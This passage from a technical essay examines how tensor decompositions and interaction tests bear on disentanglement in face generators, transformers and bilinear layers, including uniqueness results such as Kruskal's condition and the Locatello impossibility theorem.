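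The looser version lets every entry of Q vary freely. For 100 people, six emotions, four intensities and two rotations, this raises the number of parameters from 112 to 4,800. The table gives the squared error of the reconstructed codes.

| Codes | One vector per factor | Free parameter tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Person left out of the database | 170 ± 20 | 7 ± 1 |
| Random StyleGAN faces | 1,200 ± 300 | 600 ± 100 |

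With free entries, the model can produce the mean training code plus any weighted sum of the training codes' deviations from it. The factor labels no longer restrict this set, which is the same one PCA can produce. The missing person's codes lay close to this set, but no single product of factor vectors matched them well. This result does not favour addition, because an additive model would also have to build the new person from the other people's person effects, and the free version has over 40 times as many parameters.

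The successful edits are also weaker evidence for addition than they seem, because the user can adjust the strength for each face, and Anna and Ben need different strengths in the tripling table. The edits therefore suggest that people share a smile direction, but do not show that the smile vector has the same length for everyone.

Comparing direct edits with edits made through the fitted model cannot isolate the interaction either. The fitted model gives each person their own smile, but it also loses detail, which alone might make its edits look worse. A better test would use the fitted model only to compute the difference between a person's smiling and neutral codes, then add this difference to the person's original code. If the result looked no better than an edit made with the average vector, the interaction would be unimportant for editing.

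One could also compute the share of interaction in the 5,000 codes from averages alone. But each cell of that table comes from one photograph, so any error in inverting the photograph would count as interaction. Separating inversion error from interaction would require several photographs of the same person making the same expression.

A generator's activations provide similar evidence. Oldfield and colleagues moved eight faces along one channel direction by the same amount, and all eight changed in the same way. They had chosen realistic-looking starting faces and judged the results by eye. Their "multiplicative interactions" are the mixed edits described earlier. These edits are also the same for every face, so they contain no interaction between person and expression.

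### Mixed second derivatives

Even when vectors are added in the latent code, the generator can make their effects interact in the image. For example, GANSpace's wrinkle edit aged adults but not a child. In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles et al. (2020) measured this interaction and trained generators to avoid it.

In the tripling table, smiling adds 4 to Ben's code and 2 to Anna's, and the difference of 2 reveals the interaction. The same comparison works for two coordinates of a latent code. Let G be the brightness of one pixel, and move the coordinates zᵢ and zⱼ by a small step h, separately and together. The comparison

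[G(both moved) − G(only zᵢ moved) − G(only zⱼ moved) + G(neither moved)] / h²

approaches the mixed second derivative Hᵢⱼ = ∂²G/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ as h shrinks. If Hᵢⱼ is zero everywhere, the effect of one coordinate never depends on the other.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and the penalty is the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries. The penalty leaves out the diagonal entries, which measure how each coordinate's own effect curves, so an effect such as z₁³ adds nothing to it. For an image, Peebles and colleagues compute the penalty for each output and take the largest.

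Computing the whole Hessian during training would be slow, so they estimate the penalty as follows:

1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are all 1 or −1.
2. Generate outputs from z + εv, z and z − εv, with ε = 0.1.
3. Compute [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε², which approximates vᵀHv.
4. Repeat with another v, and take the variance of the results.

The variance over all possible v is twice the penalty. For example, if G = z₁z₂, vᵀHv is 2 when the two entries of v have the same sign and −2 when they differ, so the variance is 4. If G = z₁ + z₂, the variance is zero.

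Peebles and colleagues fine-tuned ProGAN generators with the penalty and compared them with generators trained equally long without it. They computed the Hessian of every pixel in 100 images. The table shows how often the largest entry lay on the diagonal, and how large the diagonal entries were on average relative to the others.

| Training images | Largest on diagonal, without penalty | Ratio | Largest on diagonal, with penalty | Ratio |
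|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and outline drawings | 64.9% | 1.6 | 81.0% | 4.5 |
| Scenes with one object | 69.3% | 1.5 | 85.7% | 5.6 |
| Scenes with two objects | 63.8% | 1.5 | 85.4% | 3.0 |

These generators have 12 latent coordinates, which gives 12 diagonal entries and 66 distinct off-diagonal ones. If all entries were equally likely to be the largest, a diagonal entry would be largest 15% of the time. Ordinary training thus already favours the diagonal, but the mixed derivatives are still about two-thirds as large as the diagonal ones, so the coordinates interact considerably in an ordinary generator's pixels.

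Reducing the interaction improved some controls. In the model of shoes and drawings, one coordinate then reliably turned drawings into shoes, always at the same value. But image quality got worse, as FID (a standard measure where lower is better) rose from 10.8 to 17.3 for the shoes and from 3.8 to 6.1 for scenes with one object.

A single coordinate can control several factors even when interaction between coordinates is low. In the scenes with two objects, one coordinate changed the colours of both, although the two colours varied independently in the training images. The penalty allows this because it restricts only how coordinates combine, not how many factors each one controls. It also allows coordinates to do nothing, and in the scenes with one object, six of the 12 coordinates had almost no effect.

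The mixed derivatives also depend on the choice of axes. The product z₁z₂ becomes (a² − b²)/2 when a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns an interaction into a sum. For a single pixel, some rotation always removes the mixed derivatives at a given point. Finding one rotation that works for thousands of pixels and many codes is much harder.

Peebles and colleagues searched for such axes in BigGAN without changing the generator. The axes with the lowest penalty included directions for rotation, zoom and colour. These directions did not separate the factors perfectly, and a strong zoom on a golden retriever could also change the background. Still, the results suggest that some of the interaction between factors in a trained generator comes from describing its latent space in the wrong coordinates.

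### Theories that limit interaction

Ben's missing smile showed that filling a gap in a table requires an assumption about interaction. Lachapelle and colleagues study decoders that assume a sum:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

An additive decoder produces an image as the sum Σₖ fₖ(zₖ), where each zₖ is a block of coordinates, such as one object's position, and each fₖ maps its block to an image. A decoder has this form if and only if it has no mixed second derivatives between blocks, which is the condition that the Hessian penalty encourages. Each fₖ can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

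Their theory also gives conditions under which an additive decoder that reproduces its training images can generate new combinations of what those images contain. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) proves a related result for scenes made of separate objects. Both results hold for the same reason that the smile vector works. Once the decoder can generate each object in each position, it can add the images together without having to learn anything more about the combination.

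Lachapelle and colleagues trained an additive decoder and an ordinary decoder on pictures of two balls that moved up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half, and only the additive decoder could draw this missing arrangement. On the unseen arrangements, the rank correlation between the learned coordinates and the true heights averaged 89.5% with the additive decoder and 73.7% with the ordinary one, over ten runs.

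In another version of the experiment, the balls could also move sideways, and the researchers removed every picture in which one ball hid part of the other. The reason is easy to see from a single pixel that is 0 when empty and 1 when a ball covers it:

| | Second ball elsewhere | Second ball here |
|---|---|---|
| First ball elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
| First ball here | 1 | 1 |

A hand in front of a mouth hides the smile completely. Such occlusion is common in photographs, and no additive decoder can represent it. Addition is therefore a poor general model of pixels, even if it works well in a latent code.

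Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relax the assumption by ranking interactions by their complexity:

| Highest order allowed | Condition on two factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no part of the output depends on both | two objects that never share a pixel |
| 1 | mixed second derivatives are zero | a sum, x + y |
| 2 | third derivatives that involve both are zero | a product, xy |

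Brady and colleagues propose that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. The front half of a car cannot move without the back half, whereas the car can move without the street. Different concepts may still interact a little, as when a shiny cube reflects a cylinder. Earlier results, including those for additive decoders, become special cases with interaction orders 0 and 1. Brady and colleagues extend the theory to order 2 and expect it to hold for higher orders, but have not proved this.

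Products between factors are therefore compatible with generalising to new combinations, provided that the interactions within each factor are more complex. Tensor models of faces do not meet this condition. A bilinear model multiplies each person parameter by each expression parameter, which is an interaction of order 2. With the expression held fixed, the code is linear in the person parameters, so the mixed second derivatives between those parameters are zero. This makes the interactions between factors more complex than those within them. The HOSVD can still separate person from expression because it uses labels that identify which photographs belong together, but these theorems do not explain why it would work without labels.

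### Sum or tensor product in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, predict the next token (a word or symbol) from the ones before it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked how a transformer represents several hidden factors at once.

Suppose two hidden switches determine which tokens appear. From the tokens so far, the first switch is on with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. If the switches are independent, the probabilities of the four combinations are products:

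| | Second on | Second off |
|---|---|---|
| First on | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First off | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A network could store this whole table, which needs three dimensions because the four numbers add up to one. Shai and colleagues call this tensor-product representation "joint". In the representation they call "factored", the network instead stores 0.8 and 0.5 in separate directions and adds the two vectors, which needs only two dimensions. This loses no information, because the table has rank one and the two numbers are enough to rebuild it.

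If two switches are always both on or both off, with equal probability, their joint probability table has 0.5 in two opposite corners and zeros elsewhere, so it has rank two. Each switch is on with probability 0.5, the same as for two fair, independent switches, so the factored representation doesn't capture that they always match.

A factored representation needs fewer dimensions than a joint one, and the difference grows quickly with the number of factors. For N factors with d states each, the joint representation needs dᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one needs N(d − 1). Shai and colleagues used five factors with d = 3, which predicts 242 dimensions for a joint representation and 10 for a factored one. They combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the token numbers, which did not reveal that there were five factors.

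Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a small transformer's activations from about 100 to 11. A factored representation, in which the factors add, would need 10 dimensions, and a joint one, in which they multiply, would need 135, so the result clearly favours adding. The network in the main experiment was 120 dimensions wide and could not have held the full joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

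Shai and colleagues checked whether the factors used separate directions by varying one factor at a time and counting the dimensions it used. The five counts added up to 14, while all the data together used 12, so the subspaces overlapped slightly but were close to perpendicular. The separation began in the token embeddings, before any further processing. These also varied in about 12 dimensions, as expected if each embedding were a sum of five parts.

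The researchers then made the factored representation inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones, which links the factors because an observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine. At every noise level tested, the transformer compressed its activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it later used more dimensions and made better predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring, since the networks passed through the simpler solution even when it was not the best one. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads tokens one at a time, showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

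This is the most direct comparison of the two forms, because the researchers knew the factors and calculated each form's prediction beforehand. Its weakness is that the data are artificial. The researchers built the factors to be independent, or nearly independent, once the token is known, and factors in natural language may not be. They consider it plausible that larger models behave the same way, but they did not test this.

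A network can store factors as a sum in its activations and still multiply their effects in its output. A transformer's last step exponentiates its scores to turn them into probabilities, which converts sums into products. When the five factors are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

### Layers that multiply

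Some networks multiply explicitly. Between its attention steps, a transformer has blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which normally apply a fixed non-linear function to each number. A bilinear layer instead computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where x is the input, W and V are matrices of weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with the suggestion, made in 2023, that such layers should be easier to interpret because a third-order tensor describes them completely.

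If w(a, i) and v(a, j) are entries of W and V, output a is

g(a) = Σ b(a, i, j) x(i) x(j), with b(a, i, j) = w(a, i)v(a, j).

The tensor b has one mode for the output and two for the input, and its entries are the weights with which each pair of inputs contributes to each output. For each output a, the corresponding slice of b is an outer product of two vectors. The layer is usually followed by a matrix P, and the combined tensor is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each row of W and V. The network's weights therefore already form a CP decomposition of the combined tensor, although training does not ensure that the individual terms mean anything.

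Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, look for more meaningful terms in three steps:

1. Choose an output direction u, such as the score for the digit 5, and add up the slices of the tensor with the weights in u. This gives a matrix Q, and the output in that direction is xᵀQx.
2. Replace Q with the average of Q and its transpose. This leaves the output unchanged, because x(i)x(j) equals x(j)x(i).
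3. Find the eigenvectors vₖ of Q and their eigenvalues λₖ, so that xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(vₖᵀx)².

The matrix for the product of two inputs, x₁x₂, has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, and the product can be rewritten as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². This form uses the same 45-degree rotation that removed the mixed derivative earlier. A pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign therefore indicates a simple product.

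In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues mattered, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit almost preserved the network's accuracy. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top and bottom strokes. The leading eigenvectors were similar between training runs, with cosines between 0.8 and 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues also describe a version of the HOSVD for when no output direction is known in advance. They flatten the two input modes into one, apply an SVD to the resulting matrix, and find the eigenvectors of each component. This uses only the output unfolding, so it is one part of the HOSVD defined earlier, without a separate input basis or a full core. The most important component separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The researchers found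 the results no easier to interpret than those from analysing each digit separately, though they expect the method to be more useful when there are many outputs.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, they found a group of weights that reverses sentiment after words like "not". As a table, with 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the task looks like this:

| | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
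| Plain | 1 | −1 |
| After "not" | −1 | 1 |

Every row and column of the table has a mean of zero, so there are no main effects and all the variation is interaction. A product of two signs reproduces the table exactly, whereas adding a single vector for "not" cannot. The output that predicts positive words after a negated negative one had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the pattern of a simple product. When that output was active, values computed from those two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

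A broader test covered three language models with up to 335 million parameters. The outputs came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on the dictionary. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 while barely changing the reconstruction error.

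A bilinear layer without bias terms can only multiply pairs of inputs, so finding products there is weak evidence about whether networks that can either add or multiply factors would multiply them. Restricting a layer to multiplication does, however, raise the loss only slightly. With the same training data, a small bilinear language model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, the layer that many current models use. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

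SwiGLU layers multiply two sets of numbers after passing one of them through a non-linear function. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed this function from TinyLlama, a trained 1.1-billion-parameter model, while continuing to train it. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy trained without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The model can therefore perform almost as well with plain products in these layers. But the weights adapted during the conversion, so the converted model may not compute the same products as the original.

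## Whether the recovered axes are unique

A Tucker decomposition alone gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to a rotation of it. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees can turn a product into a sum, so any claim about what one axis does needs such a reason from elsewhere.

### Rotating a basis and its core

Take the decomposition D = S ×₁ U₁ ×₂ U₂ ×₃ U₃ of the table of faces, and let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ = I. Replace the person basis U₁ with U₁Q and the core S with S ×₁ Qᵀ. Then

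(S ×₁ Qᵀ) ×₁ (U₁Q) = S ×₁ (U₁QQᵀ) = S ×₁ U₁,

and the new model reproduces every latent code exactly as the old one did. If the basis vectors need not be perpendicular, any invertible matrix can replace Q, with its inverse in the core, as *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* (2014) shows. Even the angles between the axes are then arbitrary.

Rotating the axes does not change the subspace they span. *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications From Two-way to Multiway Component Analysis* (2014) describes the subspaces as unique and the choice of basis within each as free. A rotation also preserves the distances between person vectors, so a method like TensorFaces, which compares whole vectors, recognises the same faces either way. The choice of axes matters when someone uses a single axis as a slider or names it.

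The HOSVD removes most of this freedom by requiring orthogonal core slices and ordering them by size. De Lathauwer and colleagues prove that each mode's singular values are unique. If they all differ, the singular vectors are unique except for their signs. If two are equal, any rotation of the corresponding vectors gives another valid HOSVD.

### A tie between two axes

In an invented example, four people's neutral codes have two coordinates, one for full cheeks and one for wrinkles, both measured from the average:

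| Person | Cheeks | Wrinkles |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 |
| Chloe | −1 | 1 |
| Dana | −1 | −1 |

When a smile doubles both coordinates, the person mode has two equal singular values, √20 ≈ 4.47. One valid pair of person vectors is (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 for the cheeks and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 for the wrinkles. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2. The first axis now runs from Anna to Dana and changes both traits at once. The rotation replaces the core's two entries of 4.47 with four of about 3.16 in absolute value, but the core's slices are still orthogonal and in order. Both versions meet every condition of the HOSVD.

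Exact ties are rare in real data, but breaking a tie can make the result worse. Suppose we add two more people to the table, one with Anna's code and one with Dana's. Cheeks and wrinkles are now correlated, and the singular values are 6.32 and 4.47. The axes are now unique, but both mix the two traits. The first follows their sum and the second their difference. When two traits vary equally, even a tiny correlation has this effect.

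The recovered axes also depend on the units of the coordinates. Doubling the wrinkle coordinate for all six people would rotate the first direction in code space to within 12 degrees of the wrinkle axis. The axes that Haas and colleagues found therefore depended on how they had rescaled their codes.

One could choose the rotation for another purpose, such as simplifying the core. De Lathauwer and colleagues note that rotating one basis of r vectors can create r(r − 1)/2 zeros in the core, or 4,950 for 100 person vectors. The slices would generally no longer be orthogonal. More zeros make a core easier to read, but they are not evidence that an axis corresponds to a human trait.

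### Kruskal's condition

A CP decomposition can have unique axes even when they are not perpendicular. For a three-mode tensor decomposed into R terms, let A, B and C be the matrices with columns aᵣ, bᵣ and cᵣ. The k-rank k_A is the largest number k for which every set of k columns of A is linearly independent, and k_B and k_C are defined the same way for B and C. A matrix with two parallel columns has k-rank 1, however high its ordinary rank.

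Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013), in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors*, review the conditions for uniqueness. The best known is Joseph Kruskal's:

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

If it holds, the tensor has rank R, and its decomposition into R terms is unique up to order and scale. One can reorder the terms, or double aᵣ and halve bᵣ, but cannot replace a₁ with a mixture of a₁ and a₂. The decomposition therefore determines the line each axis lies along, but not the axis's sign or length.

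For the original table of three people and three expressions, k_A and k_B are at most 3, so the condition allows up to four terms, because 3 + 3 + 4 = 2 × 4 + 2. With d modes, the k-ranks must add up to at least 2R + d − 1, according to *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025). The four-mode tensor that Haas and colleagues built in 2021 could therefore have a unique CP decomposition with up to 124 terms, provided each mode's k-rank is as large as possible.

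In the example of cheeks and wrinkles, the decomposition is unique only if a smile changes the two traits by different factors. The table has two terms, one per trait, so R = 2 and Kruskal's condition requires the k-ranks to add up to 6. If a smile doubles both traits, both terms have the expression vector (1, 2), so k_B = 1 and the sum is 5. Domanov and De Lathauwer report that Kruskal's condition is necessary as well as sufficient when R is 2 or 3, so this decomposition is not unique.

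If a smile instead doubles the cheek coordinate and triples the wrinkle coordinate, the expression vectors become (1, 2) and (1, 3), the sum is 6, and the decomposition is unique. A smile lengthens a pure cheek or pure wrinkle vector without turning it, but changes the direction of any mixture, so comparing neutral and smiling codes reveals the two axes. This also works for the six people with correlated traits, where the HOSVD still mixes the axes.

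If smiling adds the same vector to everyone's code, people differ in the same way in every expression. All the terms that describe these differences then have proportional expression vectors, so the CP decomposition is not unique, because uniqueness requires every factor matrix to have a k-rank of at least 2. This additive structure makes editing simple, but it prevents the decomposition from identifying the axes along which people differ.

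Kruskal's theorem also assumes that the tensor is exactly a sum of R rank-one terms. Real latent codes do not fit this form exactly. A model with the wrong number of terms may still have a unique solution, but its axes need not be meaningful.

### Multilinear ICA

Independent component analysis uses statistical independence to choose the rotation. It models the data as x = Js, where J is an invertible matrix and the entries of s are independent sources. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) restates the classical result that the sources are identifiable up to order and scale if at most one is Gaussian.

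With the original four people, cheeks and wrinkles are independent, since every combination occurs once. After the 45-degree rotation, the people's coordinates are (√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2) and (−√2, 0). The two coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. ICA can therefore distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones, although the HOSVD cannot. If both traits were Gaussian with equal variance, the coordinates would be independent after any rotation, and ICA could not identify the original axes.

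Vasilescu extended independent component analysis (ICA) to tensors. For each mode, multilinear ICA replaces the basis Uₙ with UₙW, where W is an invertible matrix, and multiplies the core by W⁻¹ along the same mode. Any invertible W leaves the fit of the Tucker model unchanged, so W can be chosen to make the parameters as independent as possible.

Its weakness is that traits may be correlated among the people in the table, as they are for the six people above. There may also be too few rows to judge independence. A hundred people are a small sample for dozens of coordinates, and three expressions are far too few. Its success at recognising faces does not show that individual axes match traits, because recognition compares whole person vectors.

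### An impossibility theorem

ICA depends on linear mixing. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that independence is not enough to make the axes unique once the decoder can be any function. If a latent code z has at least two coordinates, all independent and with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet a small change in any coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z) almost everywhere.

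Suppose a decoder G produces images from a code z, and f is an invertible function that mixes the factors in z. A second decoder that inverts f and then applies G produces the same images with the same probabilities from the code f(z). The real code therefore cannot be identified from images alone, and a representation that disentangles one code must entangle the other.

The proof constructs f as follows:

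1. Replace each coordinate with the probability of drawing a value no larger than it. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform number to a standard normal one. The codes now form a round cloud.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, that is, a rotation or reflection that mixes every coordinate with every other. The cloud keeps its shape.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution.

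For two uniform coordinates, one suitable matrix has the rows (0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, −0.5). With this matrix, f maps the code (0.5, 0.9) to about (0.13, 0.26). Raising only the first original coordinate, to (0.9, 0.9), gives about (0.32, 0.04), so both new coordinates change. Linear ICA could undo a rotation of uniform coordinates, because rotating the square makes its coordinates dependent. But f also bends the rotated square back into the original square, which makes the coordinates independent again, and a flexible decoder can undo the bending.

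Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that similar results were already known for nonlinear ICA. Their result adds an explicit construction of completely entangled codes. The theorem covers arbitrary models. It does not rule out success on real data with helpful structure, but success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, which they think researchers should state openly.

### Twelve thousand models

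Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods made useful assumptions in practice. They used six kinds of VAE, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, and every model had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the type of VAE explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The type of VAE and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed could score higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the good runs.

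The researchers also tested whether settings that worked well in one case would work in another. They compared a model trained with the best-scoring setting against a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the first model did at least as well as the second.

| | Same pictures | Different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Reusing a setting on new pictures was thus only slightly better than choosing one at random. Even a good setting does not help a user recognise a good run, because the results depend so heavily on the random seed. Locatello and colleagues also found that models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples a classifier needed.

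All of these models were VAEs trained mostly on simple pictures, and the researchers fixed the range of settings in advance, so a different range might have favoured some methods more. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a single successful run of an unsupervised method, but it gives little evidence about how often a modern face generator happens to have clean axes.

### Information that rules out the alternatives

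Researchers have replied to the theorem by adding information that a function like f would contradict.

Auxiliary labels, such as age group, record something that changes how the factors vary. Suppose cheeks have a variance of 4 and wrinkles a variance of 1 among younger people, and the reverse is true among older people. The two traits are uncorrelated in each group, and both groups have the same average code. If the groups are equally large, both traits have a variance of 2.5 overall, and every rotation of the pooled data fits equally well. But only the original axes give uncorrelated coordinates in both groups. After a 45-degree rotation, for example, the coordinates have a covariance of 1.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other.

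Recovering the axes from the two covariance matrices is a CP decomposition problem. Stacking the matrices gives a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with one term per trait. Because the variances of the two traits change in different proportions, the tensor meets Kruskal's condition, so the axes are unique up to order and scale. A nonlinear decoder requires stronger assumptions, and Cunningham points out that suitable auxiliary information is not always available.

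Weak supervision can mean knowing that two pictures share a factor without knowing its value. Locatello and colleagues suggest this kind of grouping information as a promising direction. If two photographs show the same person, their person coordinates must match. This excludes any f that mixes expression into those coordinates, but still allows a rotation among them.

Sparse change means that only a few factors differ between two related pictures, as may happen in consecutive frames of a video. If each pair of pictures differs in either cheeks or wrinkles, every difference lies along one of the true axes, whereas with rotated axes it would be a change along both. The assumption fails for traits that usually change together, as when a real smile both lifts the cheeks and creases the skin.

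Restricting the decoder rules out many alternatives, since most decoders that undo f violate the restriction. The additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues are an example, but their theorem identifies only whole blocks of coordinates, up to any invertible change within each block. Cunningham warns that such restrictions may be wrong for real data.

### Riemannian ICA

Cunningham proposes looking for independent directions around a single data point instead of searching for one code that separates the factors everywhere. The method, Riemannian ICA, requires the probability density of the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring small distances near each point. For a pretrained encoder, a natural metric measures how far the encoder's output moves when the data point moves slightly.

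From these two ingredients, Cunningham computes the "disentanglement tensor",

∇² log ρ − Ric/3,

where ρ is the density relative to the metric, ∇² takes second derivatives, and Ric corrects for the curvature of the space. Despite its name, this is not a data tensor and has no modes for people or expressions. At each point it is a square matrix of derivatives. In a flat space the correction disappears, and an off-diagonal entry is the mixed second derivative of log ρ for two coordinates. This is zero if the coordinates are independent, because the logarithm turns the product of their densities into a sum.

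The coordinates pass this test along the eigenvectors of the matrix, computed relative to the metric. These eigenvectors are unique up to order and sign if the eigenvalues all differ, but not if any are tied, as in the HOSVD. Passing the test at one point is weaker than independence, which concerns the whole distribution.

Cunningham tested the method on artificial data with 32 or 36 known sources in four curved or flat spaces, each described in two coordinate systems. The average correlation between recovered and true sources was 1.00 in all eight cases, compared with 0.38 to 0.99 for a standard version of linear ICA and 0.35 to 0.90 for a nonlinear version.

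These results confirm the mathematics, but under conditions that favoured the method. Cunningham generated the data from the method's own model, supplied the true density and metric, and gave the sources steadily decreasing spreads, which kept the eigenvalues apart. Recovery failed when the eigenvalues were too close together or the samples were too far from the chosen point. No test used a pretrained network. For such a network, the exact calculation requires third derivatives of the encoder and takes too much computation for typical models.

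### What the labels determine

In a labelled table of faces, Anna's person vector must be the same whether she is smiling or angry. A function that mixed expression into the person parameters would give her a different vector in each photograph, so the labels exclude it. A rotation inside the person subspace also changes Anna's vector, but the new vector is the same in all her photographs, so the labels cannot exclude the rotation. The labels therefore determine which subspace belongs to the person and which to the expression, but not the axes inside each subspace.

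Finding an age axis within the person subspace would require further information, such as each person's age. Even then, the result could mislead, because if the model keeps 100 person vectors for 100 people, some direction will match any list of 100 ages exactly, including a shuffled one. A direction counts as evidence of an age axis only if it also predicts the ages of people outside the table.

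An edit that uses a whole row does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the expression basis changes the row for anger, but the core changes with it, so the latent code stays the same. In the emotion directions of Haas and colleagues, the emotion itself is likewise independent of the choice of axes, but its intensity depends on a single HOSVD axis. Oldfield and colleagues relied on individual axes throughout.

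## Whether a tensor decomposition can test for disentanglement

An HOSVD of a table of faces gives person and expression separate parameters whatever the table's entries are, so it can't show that a latent direction n changes only a face's expression. Testing that claim requires a prediction that could be wrong, such as the latent code for a combination of person and expression that was left out of the table.

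### Exact fit and perpendicular bases

An HOSVD that keeps all its basis vectors reproduces any data tensor exactly, and the basis vectors of each mode are perpendicular by construction. Both properties hold even for a tensor of random numbers.

In the additive table used earlier, Anna's codes are 1 and 3 and Ben's are 2 and 4. If we shuffle the numbers so that Anna has 1 and 4 and Ben has 3 and 2, smiling raises Anna's code and lowers Ben's. The HOSVD still fits exactly with orthonormal bases, but the basis vectors point in different directions and the core entries are 7.24 and 2.76 instead of 7.73 and 0.52. However, a small second entry doesn't reliably indicate separation, because the table in which a smile triples the code has no second entry even though its factors interact.

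An editor needs to know whether, in code space, the differences between people are perpendicular to the differences between expressions. The perpendicular basis vectors also cannot show this. A person basis vector has one number per person and an expression basis vector has one number per expression, so the two cannot be compared. In the additive table, the differences in code space are parallel because each code has two equal coordinates. Ben's neutral code differs from Anna's by (1, 1), and a smile adds (2, 2), so the code (3, 3) could be Anna smiling or a new person with a neutral face.

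The same caution applies to a generator's activations. Oldfield and colleagues write each activation tensor as itself multiplied along every mode by UUᵀ, where U is that mode's basis. The bases span everything in the activations, so this multiplication leaves the tensor unchanged. The equation would hold for an untrained generator too, so their evidence for separation comes from the edits.

A flat boundary between smiling and neutral codes can be equally uninformative. The database of Haas and colleagues has 5,000 codes with 9,216 coordinates each. Unless some codes are weighted combinations of others, a flat boundary can separate them into any two groups, even if the labels are shuffled. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using far more codes than coordinates and checking their boundaries on held-out codes.

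### Rank-one and full-rank parameters

The StyleGAN work comes closest to a test when Haas and colleagues compare a rank-one fit, which has one vector per factor, with a full-rank fit, which lets every entry of the parameter tensor vary freely. The full-rank fit reduced the squared error from about 170 to 7 for a person left out of the database, and from about 1,200 to 600 for random StyleGAN codes, but it has 4,800 parameters, compared with 112 for the rank-one fit.

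The full-rank fit also ignores the factor labels. Swapping Anna's smile with Ben's anger in the table would leave its error unchanged.

The extra parameters alone can explain the improvement on random codes, without any facial structure. Adding 4,800 randomly chosen directions to the rank-one fit would remove, on average, 4,800/9,216, or 52%, of the remaining squared error. For the random codes, this would leave about 575, close to the reported 600 ± 100.

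For the person left out, random directions would leave an error of about 82, compared with the reported 7, so the training codes clearly contain directions that suit a new face from the same database. But the full-rank fit ignores the labels, so the low error is not evidence that the factors are separate.

Part of the rank-one error may also come from the optimisation. Haas and colleagues fitted both models by gradient descent. The full-rank problem has a single lowest error, but the rank-one problem can have several local minima, and gradient descent may stop at a poor one.

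A fairer comparison would give the competing models equal numbers of parameters. An additive model with one weight for each of the 100 people, six emotions, four intensities and two rotations also has 112 parameters, as does PCA with 112 components. One could also shuffle the people separately for each expression before computing the HOSVD. If the rank-one error stayed near 170, the person labels would contribute nothing to the fit.

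Even then, the comparison would measure reconstruction, and parameters that reconstruct a code well can still give bad edits. The transfer errors in the 2021 paper are more relevant because they are measured after substituting a known expression or rotation vector. But Haas and colleagues computed them on the same code from which they had fitted the person vector. They also held out whole people, so they never tested predictions of a new expression for someone from that person's other expressions.

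### Parallelism and cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists have developed two measures that do make such predictions. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons while two monkeys responded to pictures by releasing or holding a button. The rules switched without warning between two contexts. Context, action and reward each had two values, giving eight conditions. The average firing rates in each condition form a vector, much like a latent code.

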